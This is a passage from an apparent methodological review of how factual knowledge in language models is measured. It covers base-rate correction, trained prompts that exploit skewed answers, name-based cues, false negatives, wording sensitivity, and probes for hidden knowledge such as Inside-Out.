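Precision at 1 can miss changes further down the ranking. When Semenov and Sennrich replaced Croatian templates with fluent sentences, the share of facts with the right object ranked first fell from 70.7% to 70.4%, while the right object's average rank improved from 2.9 to 2.7. Hits at k can be too generous when the candidate list is short, because random rankings also score well, as with the attention heads. For short lists, only the first-place score is very informative.

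A test with many relations also needs an average, which can be taken over relations or over facts. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) lists the scores of BERT-base, a smaller version of BERT-large, on every LAMA relation. The model scored 73.8% on the 233 facts of "capital of" and 2.8% on the 996 facts about which countries have diplomatic relations with each other. Averaging the two relations' scores gives 38.3%, but pooling their 1,229 facts gives 16.3%.

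The average over relations is usually called the macro-average, and the score pooled over all facts the micro-average. However, Zhong and colleagues call their scores micro-averaged even though their formula averages over relations. Kalo and Fichtel also average over relations. Wiland and colleagues pool the facts, which works for *BEAR* because most of its relations are of similar size. They point out that in WIKI-UNI, another test set, 7 of the 41 relations contain more than half of the facts, so a pooled score there would mostly reflect those seven.

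### What a constant guess can earn

The usual way to account for the base rate is to rescale the score so that a constant guess gets 0 and a perfect readout gets 1:

corrected score = (accuracy − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

*None of the Others* (2025) applies this formula, a form of Cohen's kappa, to exam questions with three or four options, using the score of a random guess as the base. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) rescales scores the same way but with a separate base for each kind of test, so that scores on tests with different numbers of options can be compared.

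The table uses the scores that Zhong and colleagues report for BERT-base with LAMA's handwritten prompts. For capitals, the base rate is the average of LAMA's two one-to-one relations.

| Relation | Readout | Accuracy (%) | Base rate (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | Always "French" | 60.1 | 60.1 | 0 |
| Native language | BERT-base | 72.2 | 60.1 | 30 |
| Official language | BERT-base | 54.6 | 17.0 | 45 |
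| Capital | BERT-base | 62.1 | 1.8 | 61 |
| Continent | BERT-base | 25.4 | 72.3 | −169 |

Always answering "French" scores almost as well on native languages as BERT-base does on capitals. The correction lowers the score for always answering "French" to 0 and barely changes BERT-base's score on capitals. After the correction, BERT-base's highest score in the table is on capitals instead of native languages.

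The continent score is negative because the constant guess is "Antarctica", the answer to most of the sampled facts, while BERT-base answered each question separately. The score doesn't show that BERT-base learned nothing about continents. For the mountain Snowdon, it answered "Wales", which is true but isn't a continent.

When one answer is much more common than the others, the baseline should be the score from always guessing that answer. If a list had 50 languages, a random guess would score 2%, and correcting for that would still leave a readout that always answers "French" with 59%, which could be mistaken for knowledge.

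A model can also get a raw score above zero without having learned anything the test can detect. Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, turned Wikidata facts into 18,486 multiple-choice questions on which random guessing scores 8.64%. The models they tested scored between 6.58% and 57.59%, or between −2% and 54% after correcting for guessing.

### Prompts that learn the answers

A model can beat the base rate by guessing from the subject's name, without knowing anything about that subject. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) defines a "no knowledge baseline" for models trained on biographies, which is the best score possible without knowledge of the individual. A model that beats this baseline must have learned something about particular people. For real facts, nobody can calculate the baseline exactly, because nobody knows every pattern in the data.

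Zhong and colleagues estimated it with two simple classifiers, which they fitted to Wikidata facts that don't appear in LAMA. The first always returns the relation's commonest object in the training facts. The second, Naive Bayes, also uses each token w in the subject's name:

score(o) = P(o | relation) × Π P(o | w), multiplying over every token w in the name

The first classifier scored 17.3% on LAMA and Naive Bayes scored 24.6%. On manufacturers, Naive Bayes scored 62.0%, compared with 8.9% for the most common answer, because it could learn that a car with "Chevrolet" in its name is made by Chevrolet. On memberships it scored 59.6%, compared with 2.2%, mostly by learning that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA. On the two one-to-one relations it scored only 0.3%, because knowing other countries' capitals doesn't help predict Kenya's.

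Any prompt tuned on known facts can exploit the same patterns. OptiPrompt, introduced by Zhong and colleagues, replaces or surrounds the words that express the relation with a few trainable vectors. Training adjusts these vectors, but not BERT itself, until BERT gives a high probability to the correct objects of 800 known facts. This raised BERT-base's score on LAMA from 31.1% to 48.6%.

A trained prompt can learn the answer distribution because it has parameters to fit. Five vectors of 768 numbers each give it 3,840 parameters. Making "French" more probable for every subject immediately reduces the training error on native languages, whether or not BERT has stored each person's native language. The training procedure doesn't distinguish this solution from one that gets BERT to retrieve a stored fact.

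To measure how often trained prompts can produce right answers by guessing, Zhong and colleagues reset all of BERT-base's parameters to random values, so that the model contained no facts, and then trained prompts for it. OptiPrompt still got 19.9% of the answers right, compared with 50.8% using the real BERT-base on the same facts. Nearly all of the random model's correct answers were the most common object.

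Prompts made of ordinary words have the same problem. AutoPrompt, an earlier method by Shin and colleagues, searches for a string of tokens that works well on training facts. Its prompt for the position a person held made BERT-base answer "bishop" for every subject in LAMA, although that is the right answer for 27.3% of the facts. A small change to a readable prompt can also make the model favor one answer. BERT-base answered "bishop" 9.5% of the time with "X has the position of ___" and 50.9% of the time with "X has the position of a ___", one of the wordings that Jiang and colleagues had collected.

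Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact is easy if Naive Bayes predicts it correctly, or if BERT-base does so after its input embeddings or all of its parameters are randomly reset and the model is retrained on the training facts. All other facts are hard.

| Prompt | All facts (%) | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Official language, easy (%) | Official language, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
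| Handwritten | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 | 43.7 | 57.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues' wordings | 34.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 | 53.8 | 57.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 | 88.8 | 43.4 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 | 87.3 | 51.2 |
| Number of facts | 34,039 | 10,546 | 23,493 | 197 | 769 |

On hard facts, the first two replacements for the handwritten prompt gained only one or two points, so most of their improvement was probably learned from the training facts. OptiPrompt gained about nine points on the same hard facts, which suggests that it also retrieves facts the handwritten prompt misses.

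Official languages are one example of why it is useful to score easy and hard facts separately. OptiPrompt scores 58.6% overall on this relation, four points more than the handwritten prompt. It got about 86 more of the easy facts right but about 47 fewer of the hard ones. The handwritten prompt would therefore be better for filling in facts that are hard to guess, despite its lower total.

For capitals, only 2 of 702 facts are easy, and the handwritten prompt scored 62.1% against OptiPrompt's 61.3%. Some of the hard facts can still be guessed. In another control, OptiPrompt got 11.8% of the capitals right from a BERT-base with random input embeddings, including about 80 hard ones. None of these correct answers came from giving the most common answer. OptiPrompt was probably copying from names such as Sarajevo Canton, whose capital is Sarajevo.

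The label "easy" has the opposite limitation, because a model may well have stored a fact that is also easy to guess. The split can show how much of a score is open to doubt, but not how BERT arrived at a particular answer.

### Skewed answers and revealing names

If models were recalling facts, their answers should change when the test has a different mix of right answers. Cao, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) by building WIKI-UNI, in which every object of a relation is the right answer equally often. The five most common right answers per relation cover about six times as large a share of the facts in LAMA as in WIKI-UNI, but the models' predictions hardly changed between the two. On WIKI-UNI, the five most common predictions per relation still covered more than 52% of the facts, close to LAMA's distribution of right answers and far from WIKI-UNI's.

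Part of this preference comes from the prompt. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) reports that every prompt tested was biased towards certain answers, and that AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt were much more biased than the others. On a test like LAMA, where some answers are more common than others, a bias towards the most common answer can raise the score. Correcting for the bias while the model runs lowered the inflated scores but also improved fact retrieval by up to 10 points.

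*BEAR* is balanced in the same way, so the score of a random guess can serve as the base rate. Correcting for it lowers Llama-2-13B's score from 66.9% to 65% and BERT-large's from 19.9% to 16%. To balance the dataset, Wiland and colleagues had to drop relations with too few usable objects. A balanced test also doesn't show how many cells of a real table a model would fill correctly, because in a real column of official languages, for example, English should appear far more often than Icelandic.

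Balancing doesn't stop a model from guessing the answer from the subject's name. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze noticed in *E-BERT* (2019) that BERT predicts a native language that suits a person's name, even when it has no factual basis for doing so. Guessing this way works well on LAMA, and it would also work well for the trained probes described earlier.

LAMA-UHN, short for "unhelpful names", is a subset of the LAMA benchmark made with two filters. The first removes a fact if the answer appears in the subject's name, as with the Apple Watch and its maker. The second applies to questions about people. For the French actor Jean Marais, it checks whether BERT identifies "Jean" or "Marais" as a common French name. If so, the filter removes the question, because a correct answer of "French" is not enough evidence that BERT has stored anything about Marais himself.

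Zhong and colleagues found that BERT-base with handwritten prompts scored 31.1% on LAMA and 21.8% on LAMA-UHN, while a constant guess scored 22.0% and 23.8%. On average, BERT-base was no better than a constant guess once the helpful names were removed. That average includes relations on which it did well, such as capitals, and others on which the prompt itself failed. OptiPrompt's score fell from 48.6% to 38.4%.

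Later tests mostly adopted the first filter, which removes facts whose answer appears in the subject's name. Wiland and colleagues compare the strings of subject and object, and Kalo and Fichtel remove triples such as the one linking the Kenya national rugby league team to rugby league. Comparing strings doesn't catch answers that a model could guess from an Italian-sounding name, so a high score on a person's language or nationality still needs a control such as Naive Bayes.

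### Right answers that count as wrong

The opposite error is marking a true answer wrong, and one cause is a reference that lists only some of the right objects. Kalo and Fichtel give the example of Barack Obama, who speaks English and Indonesian. If the reference lists only English, the test marks "Indonesian" as an error. Petroni and colleagues removed other valid answers before ranking, but they could remove only the ones in their data. Kalo and Fichtel found that only 1,035 of LAMA's 31,479 subject-relation pairs list more than one object, although 16 of its 41 relations are many-to-many, so much of the data is probably incomplete.

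Wiland and colleagues left the material an object is made of out of *BEAR*, because Wikidata often lists only a few main components. They also left out places of residence, because people move and a model trained at the same time as the reference data would have an advantage. Any reference from a fixed date has this problem. *BEAR*'s facts come from a January 2022 copy of Wikidata, when Boris Johnson was Britain's prime minister, so a model trained on newer text could be marked wrong for naming a successor.

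Checking a sample of the rejected answers by hand gives an estimate of how much this matters. If the accuracy is a and a share r of the rejected answers turn out to be true, then

adjusted accuracy = a + (1 − a) × r

If measured accuracy is 50% and one in ten of the rejected answers is true, the adjusted accuracy is 55%. Checking the accepted answers in the same way finds errors in the reference that raised the model's score.

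Templates also cause false errors. In LAMA's citizenship prompt, "X is ___ citizen", an adjective fits the blank, but the expected answer is a country name. For the Norwegian Jens Evensen, BERT-base answered "Danish" when the expected answer was "Norway". It got 0.0% of 966 facts right with this prompt and 41.5% with Jiang and colleagues' wording, "X is a citizen of ___". Much of the gain was on hard facts (31.9% against 0.0%), so it didn't come only from better guessing. The template caused the 0.0% result, so a score that combines it with results for other relations understates what BERT-base had stored.

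The problem is larger in languages where words change form. In Multilingual LAMA, the Russian template for a birthplace uses the masculine form of "was born", which is ungrammatical for the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. As described earlier, fluent whole sentences raised Llama-2-7B's scores in Russian, Czech and Indonesian. These are Semenov and Sennrich's results for the other six languages, with 50 wrong candidates for each fact:

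| Language | Right object first, template (%) | Right object first, fluent sentence (%) | Mean rank, template | Mean rank, fluent sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 58.7 | 76.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Danish | 56.8 | 64.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Ukrainian | 48.8 | 52.5 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Chinese | 2.0 | 5.9 | 20.0 | 15.7 |
| Spanish | 72.5 | 72.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Croatian | 70.7 | 70.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

The rows aren't comparable because each language has its own set of facts. The Chinese template score is no better than a random guess. Most of the Chinese gains came from sentences that kept a name's Latin spelling or added it in brackets, so part of the model's difficulty was recognising who the question was about.

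The candidate list also needs the right word forms. In Russian, the correct inflected form of an object ranked on average 5.8 places above its dictionary form with the templates and 8.6 places above with the fluent sentences. A list that contains only dictionary forms would penalise a model for correct grammar. Semenov and Sennrich accepted both forms. They also tried accepting every alias in Wikidata, which raised all the scores but didn't change which kind of prompt did best.

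### Sensitivity to wording

If a model knows a fact, it should give the same answer when the question is harmlessly reworded. Chetvergov and colleagues found that neutral rewording changed accuracy by as much as 26.5 points. When the wording was designed to mislead, models got wrong up to 79.4% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Only between 0.04% and 27.5% of answers switched to a false label suggested in the question, so most of the new errors weren't simply cases of the model adopting that label.

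An average over many relations can hide such effects. The overall scores of Wiland and colleagues' 22 models vary by only 0.2 to 1.3 points between templates, but one of them, the smaller BERT, lost most of its accuracy on capitals when the wording changed. Studies should therefore report the variation for each relation.

One can also count a fact only if the model answers correctly under more than one wording. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a question enters the main experiment only if the model answers both the original and an independent paraphrase correctly. This filters out most lucky guesses, since a model that picks at random from 25 candidates passes one wording 4% of the time and both wordings 0.16% of the time. It does not filter out a steady bias, because a model that always answers "French" passes both wordings for every French speaker. It also rejects a fact that the model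 has stored but retrieves under only one of the two wordings.

Changing the language of a question is another way to vary its wording. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, asked four models the same questions repeatedly in six languages and measured how much the distributions of answers differed between languages. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the average distance was 0.13 for capitals and 0.41 for occupations. Some of the difference isn't error, since a person can have two occupations or nationalities and each language may favour a different true answer. A question about a capital normally has one correct answer, so a change between languages is better evidence that at least one of the answers is wrong.

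### Example pairs instead of instructions

Rewording a prompt can also leak information about the answer. Khan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, point out that "X is elected ___" works better than "X has the position of ___" for extracting the positions people held. The word "elected" rules out jobs like professor, so some of the improvement comes from the prompt rather than from the model's knowledge.

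Their method removes the instruction entirely. To ask when Einstein was born, they give the model other pairs and let it work out the relation:

Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein

For Albert Einstein's birth year, a continuation of "1879" counts as correct. One example pair isn't enough to establish that the prompt is about birth years. After "Albert Einstein 1879", Llama-2-7B completed "Peter Grünberg" with 2007, the year he won the Nobel Prize, instead of 1939, the year he was born. Khan and colleagues settled on 50 pairs, beyond which the scores of the models they tried were fairly stable.

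They compared this with handwritten prompts, and with prompts a program had mined from text, on 12 relations and four models. They scored each in two ways. In open answering, the right object had to appear in the text the model generated. In the multiple-choice test, it had to be the most probable of 100 objects from the same relation.

| Query | Open answering (%) | Choice from 100 objects (%) |
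|---|---|---|
| Mined prompts | 32 | 50 |
| Handwritten prompts | 45 | 71 |
| 50 example pairs | 61 | 78 |

The pairs beat the handwritten prompts by 16 points when the model answered freely, but by only 7 when it had to choose from the list. Much of their advantage therefore comes from showing what an answer looks like, which a candidate list also does. The remaining 7 points suggest that the pairs convey the relation better than the handwritten prompts do.

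The examples in the prompt have to be correct. When Khan and colleagues replaced 40 of 200 pairs with invented people and birth years, Mistral-7B's probabilities for the real people around them barely changed. When they instead gave 40 real laureates false birth years, the probabilities for the people around them fell sharply. An error in the reference data can therefore distort the results through both the prompt and the scoring.

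Example pairs bring back the problem with trained prompts, because they show the model which answers are common. If 30 of 50 pairs have the answer "French", the model can learn to say "French". Khan and colleagues report one of their largest gains on the position a sportsperson plays, where the multiple-choice score rose from 17% to 43%. In LAMA, always answering with the most common position scores 41.7%. Both sets of facts come from T-REx, but the samples differ, so the base rates may too. Still, a constant guess could explain most of the gain, and a comparison with the base rate in their own data would show whether it does.

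### What to report with a score

Five pieces of information make a restricted readout's score interpretable, and the table gives them for two of the tests above. A report of the score should also state the averaging method and the date of the reference data.

| What to report | *BEAR* | 50 example pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate set and its size | The relation's objects: 5 to 25 in most relations, up to 60 in one-to-one relations | The right object and 99 others sampled from the same relation |
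| Constant-guess score | 4.7%, the same as a random guess | 1% for a random guess, but more for a constant guess if the answers are skewed |
| Held-out subjects | No training on facts, so none needed | 5,000 facts to draw examples from and 20,000 others for testing |
| Prompt variation | Three templates per relation (66.9% ± 1.0 for Llama-2-13B) | Five random draws of examples, on birth years |
| Unrestricted score | Not in the main results | 61%, against 78% with the list, on 12 relations |

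## Does picking the right candidate show that the model knows the fact?

A restricted readout produces choices, and people who use the resulting table usually treat the right ones as facts that the model knows. Getting from a right choice to a stored fact takes an argument with three premises:

- The readout ranks the true object above every other candidate.
- The list doesn't reveal which object belongs to which subject.
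- No other cue explains the ranking.

If all three conditions hold, the model stores the fact. Any of them can fail unnoticed, and even when they all hold, people can disagree about whether storing a fact amounts to knowing it.

### Testing the premises

The true object can rank first because the candidate list omits the model's preferred answer. In the invented example about Australia, model B preferred Sydney and chose Canberra only when every candidate was a national capital. It does have some information, since it scores Canberra far above Wellington. But we wouldn't say that a person knew the capital of Australia if they answered "Sydney" and said "Canberra" only after hearing that Sydney isn't the capital of any country.

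The same list also supplies the "capital" part of the triple. It contains only one Australian city, so a model that knows only that Canberra is in Australia will choose correctly. The model still has to match cities to countries itself, because every country shares the same list. This may partly explain why Llama-2-7B often chose the right city when the Czech prompt used the wrong word for "capital". Adding large cities that aren't capitals to the list removes much of this help.

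If the options for Kenya's capital are Nairobi and Oslo, the model only needs to know which city is in Africa. Picking one of n equally likely candidates takes log₂ n bits of information, which is 7.6 bits for 193 capitals and 1 bit for two. A model can therefore choose correctly between two cities while lacking most of the information needed to pick the capital from all 193.

Comparing two candidates can also miss information when the model favours the same one on every question. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did. The model answered YES every time, so it scored exactly 50%, and restricting it to YES and NO changed nothing. Yet in 88.7% of pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the gap between the logits of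 YES and NO was larger for the valid one. Counting an answer as YES only when the gap exceeded a cutoff fitted on other problems, instead of zero, raised accuracy to 81.0%.

The assumption about other cues fails when the subject's name contains the answer. A model that ranks "Mexico City" first for Mexico may just be matching strings. One could test this by adding "Kenya City" to the candidates for Kenya and checking whether the model ranks it above Nairobi. Villuri and colleagues looked for cues in the candidates by removing the premises and checking whether a trained classifier could still separate valid conclusions from invalid ones. It scored 0.817 without the premises and 0.962 with them. Guessing would score 0.5, so the wording of the conclusions alone provided substantial cues.

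The hardest case is a model that picks the correct answer from a long, fair list of candidates under every control but never states the fact. All three premises seem to hold here, and the disagreement is about what "know" means.

### Four accounts of knowing a fact

On one account, a model knows a fact if it gives the right answer without being shown any options. Most users need this ability, and with so many possible strings, lucky guesses are rare for most relations. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) uses a demanding version of this test. It asks four questions about each fact, two asking for the object and two for the subject, and collects eight answers to each question. The model knows the fact if more than half of its gradable answers to every question are right. However, a model may fail because of how the question is asked. The small models described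 earlier scored near zero when the prompt was a list request, although they could complete the same facts as sentences.

Others accept a right choice from a list of alternatives as showing that the model knows the fact. The best defence of this view is that it separates what a model has learned about a subject from its skill at phrasing an answer. Wu, Khan and colleagues, who queried models with example pairs, point out that such a test can leave open whether the model connects a relation with the word for it. A model that continues "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin" has matched the relation between each country and its city, but it hasn't shown that it connects that relation with the word "capital". All the problems with lists apply to this view too.

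Requiring the model to rank the right object above every plausible wrong one fixes some of those problems. For example, the candidates for Australia's capital would have to include Sydney, because it is a plausible answer. This requirement is hard to meet in practice, because a question about who someone is married to has billions of wrong answers.

On the strictest account, a model knows a fact only if it can use it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that can complete "The capital of Germany is" but can't work out where the German parliament sits, so its knowledge looks more like a memorised phrase. They note that neither continuing a list of pairs nor answering a prompt in words guarantees that a model can use the fact elsewhere. But such a failure might come from the model's reasoning rather than from not knowing the fact. Someone who knows that Amsterdam is the Dutch capital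 might wrongly infer that the parliament is there, when it sits in The Hague.

### Recognising a name without recalling it

People often recognise a name that they can't recall. Someone who can't name the capital of Kazakhstan may pick Astana from a list at once. Psychologists have studied two related experiences since the 1960s. In the "tip of the tongue" state, a person is sure they know a word but can't produce it. In the "feeling of knowing", a person who can't recall an answer predicts that they would recognise it. We usually say that the person who picks Astana knows the capital but can't think of it, partly because the name often comes back with some effort. A single choice from a list provides no such evidence.

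Calderon and colleagues tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, collecting about 4.5 million answers. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the text that precedes the fact in the article and had it continue the sentence or answer a question. They call a fact "encoded" if the model succeeds at either task. They also wrote a multiple-choice version of each question, with three wrong options.

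GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but couldn't recall 26 to 34% of them without first generating a chain of reasoning. The difference was largest for obscure subjects, as the figures for Gemini-3-Pro show:

| | Most-viewed fifth of pages (%) | Least-viewed fifth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5 | 94.5 |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6 | 63.3 |

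Nearly all the models did worse when the question gave the object and asked for the subject. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. So the models could often recognise an answer that they couldn't produce. In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not recalled, and no more than 20% of those that were not encoded.

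There is good evidence that models store facts they fail to recall, although both parts of the test have weaknesses. The preceding text, which has a median length of 100 words, might help a model infer the answer, though the researchers tried to discard facts that could be guessed from it. A model can also answer a multiple-choice question with four options by elimination. If the wrong options were easier to rule out in the reverse questions, the models would look better at recognition than they are.

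### Inside-Out and hidden knowledge

El Hamdani's restricted readouts and Calderon's questions both use a model's outputs. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether a model's hidden states contain factual knowledge that its output probabilities don't show. They needed one definition of knowledge that works for both, and based it on ranking. For a question q, take every pair of one right and one plausible wrong answer, and a rule that scores answers:

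K = (number of pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (number of pairs)

The full definition averages K over all phrasings of the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if K is 1 and 0 otherwise, so it counts only facts for which every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. A scoring rule is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it may use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal rule gives a higher average K than every external rule, by more than chance variation would explain.

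They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all trained to follow instructions, on about 1,700 questions each. The questions come from Wikidata triples and cover spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They left out capitals because they consider them easier to guess, with only about 200 possible answers.

Nobody can list every plausible answer to a question like who someone's spouse is, so the researchers used the model to generate the wrong answers. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer, sampled 1,000 more, and added the reference answer if it was missing, which happened for 64% of questions. Another language model judged which answers were right. The researchers checked 1,080 of its judgments by hand and estimated its accuracy at over 99%. Exact string matching would have found only 19 to 40% of the right answers, depending on the relation.

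The study compared three external scores: the probability of the whole answer, the same probability corrected for length, and the probability that the model picks "correct" over "incorrect" when asked to judge the answer. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and answer.

One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave these scores:

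| Answer | Right? | Probability of the answer | Probability of "correct" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs. Ranked by the answer's own probability, "Volvo" is above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" is above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, which gives a K of 1. But its highest score is 0.465, so as a classifier it would reject all six answers. K measures only the order of the answers, so a perfect K doesn't require confidence in the right answer.

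The probe gave the highest average K for all three models on all four relations. Its K averaged 40% higher than that of the best external score, so if the best external K were 0.50, the probe's would be 0.70. The lead was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the probability the model gave to "correct" when checking an answer, so the models were better at checking answers than at producing them, even when judged without access to their hidden states.

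For 56% of questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. The share fell to 7.2% under a stricter test that also excluded questions where the model gave the right answer in other words or assigned the reference answer a probability of 1% or more. Gekhman and colleagues describe this as knowledge hidden so deeply that the model almost never states it, and they compare it to having an answer on the tip of the tongue.

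### Does the trained scorer add knowledge of its own?

The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores required no training. If the probe learned facts, or ways of guessing them, some of the hidden knowledge would come from the probe rather than the model.

Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training set, and for marriages they made sure that nobody who appeared as a subject in one set was an object in the other. They trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could answer, using the model's right answer as the positive example and a wrong answer sampled from the same model as the negative one. This should teach the probe to tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas training on the model's ordinary mistakes might have taught it to detect whether the model knows the answer at all. They argue for this choice without testing the alternatives.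 Doubling the training data from 1,000 to 2,000 questions hardly changed the results, so the probe probably isn't learning facts from its examples.

These precautions make it unlikely that the probe memorised the answers, but it could still rely on cues in the wording. The researchers removed questions containing the reference answer, but the Volvo question stayed in because it contains "Volvo" and the reference answer is "Volvo Buses". A probe that prefers answers resembling the subject's name would rank the candidates for this question perfectly.

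The form of the answers could be another cue. Every positive training example matched Wikidata's name for the object, while the negatives were sampled at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. A probe could learn to prefer names that look like database entries. In the 9% of questions where the model never gave the reference answer, that answer was the only candidate taken from the database. When the probe picked from the model's own samples, accuracy rose from 21.2% for the model's most likely answer to 23.7%. When the researchers added the missing reference answers, it rose to 32.0%. The larger gain came where the probe could use this cue, which gives some reason for concern, but hidden knowledge should also make the most difference there.

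A typed candidate list, in which the wrong candidates are also Wikidata names from the same relation, would test this because the form of the candidates would no longer distinguish them from the reference answer. One could also train a classifier on the answers alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies a similar rule to questions, treating a probe as evidence about the model only to the extent that it beats a classifier given features such as the question's year, domain and length.

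Such baselines can be strong. Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions and found that ten visible features of the answer, such as length and format, predicted correctness better than a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model (0.947 against 0.818). Those models often failed by writing fragments, so the result may not carry over to answers that are short names.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on another model's hidden states usually did about as well as probes on the model's own, because the models got the same questions right about 80% of the time on factual tests. Where the models differed, the model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. This is modest evidence that hidden states contain something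 specific to a model's own memory. But the probes predict only whether the model will succeed, and its hidden states might reflect uncertainty even if it hasn't stored the right answer.

A probe can read information that the model never uses. Both *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and *What do your logits know?* (2026) stress this limit. If knowing a fact means being able to use it, even a perfect probe can't show whether the model knows the fact.

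### Latent facts are easier to learn

If a model knows a fact that it rarely states, that knowledge should have effects beyond the test that found it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) looked for an effect on learning in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*. They used medical terms and their codes, such as "ataxia" and HP:0001251, from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of symptoms. They sampled 50 answers per term from Llama-3.1-8B and counted a fact as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right. Then they fine-tuned the model on 800 term-code pairs for 20 passes through the data.

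| | Latent | Not latent |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by epoch 20 (%) | 98.4 | 69.7 |
| Average epochs to learn | 2.9 | 11.4 |

Before training, the model's most likely answer was right for 2.8% of the terms, and afterwards for 71.9%. These figures imply that only about 60 of the 800 facts were latent. At any point in training, among the facts the model hadn't yet learned, it was about 2.6 times as likely to learn a latent one as one that wasn't latent (the paper's table gives 2.72). This comparison adjusts for how often the term and its code appear in medical articles and how many diseases the catalogue links to the term, so those measures of popularity don't fully explain the difference. The model learned facts that appeared in at least 10% of samples faster still.

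Luck explains little of the model's success in finding the right code within 50 guesses. The catalogue has 18,961 terms. If the model guessed evenly among their codes, 50 guesses would find the right one for about two of the 800 terms.

Facts that the model never saw in fine-tuning give stronger evidence. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained it on 400 pairs from another catalogue, the Gene Ontology, and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong. It gave the right code for 22 of them at some point during training, and was about 14 times as likely to do so for latent facts as for the rest. The training pairs didn't contain these codes, so the model had probably learned them earlier. With only 22 cases, the factor of 14 is very uncertain and could plausibly be as low as 4 or as high as 43. Latent knowledge also didn't clearly protect facts that the model already stated correctly. It gave a wrong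 answer to 24 of 43 such facts at least once during training.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's study supports treating rarely stated facts as partly stored. This doesn't extend to the 7.2% of cases in *Inside-Out*, though, because a fact that never appears in 1,000 samples would almost certainly not appear in 50, and the study would have classed it as not latent.

### What would separate the accounts

Calderon and colleagues suggest that what looks like hidden knowledge may be ordinary knowledge that needs the right prompt. Villuri and colleagues offer a way to tell when a prompt or a new cutoff is enough. They compare the model's output scores with a probe in cases where its answers are no better than chance:

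| Diagnosis | Output scores | Probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Rank answers well | Ranks answers well | A new cutoff or solved examples |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks answers well | Access to hidden states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing short of new information |

In their logic task, most of the apparent hidden knowledge was miscalibration. The probe beat the output scores by 0.076 for the smallest model and by 0.008 for one with 8 billion parameters. But the prompt included the premises, so the task didn't test stored facts. A single cutoff also can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't change K.

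One could test for hidden knowledge by repeating the questions from *Inside-Out* where the probe ranked first an answer the model hadn't stated, this time giving the model the preceding text from Wikipedia or time to reason. If the model then states the answers, it needed a better prompt. If it doesn't, and the probe still ranks those answers first against a list of Wikidata names, the case for hidden knowledge becomes much stronger.

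The same approach would work for facts that only a candidate list recovers. One could ask a follow-up question that depends on the fact, such as which river runs through the country's capital, without naming the city. If the model answers correctly more often for countries whose capital it picked from the list than for countries where it picked wrongly, the choice reflects information the model can use. The comparison would have to match countries by how often they appear in text, since a model is likely to do better on both questions for France than for Palau. One could also fine-tune the model on half of the column and check whether the capitals it had picked from the list start to appear in its free answers for the other half.
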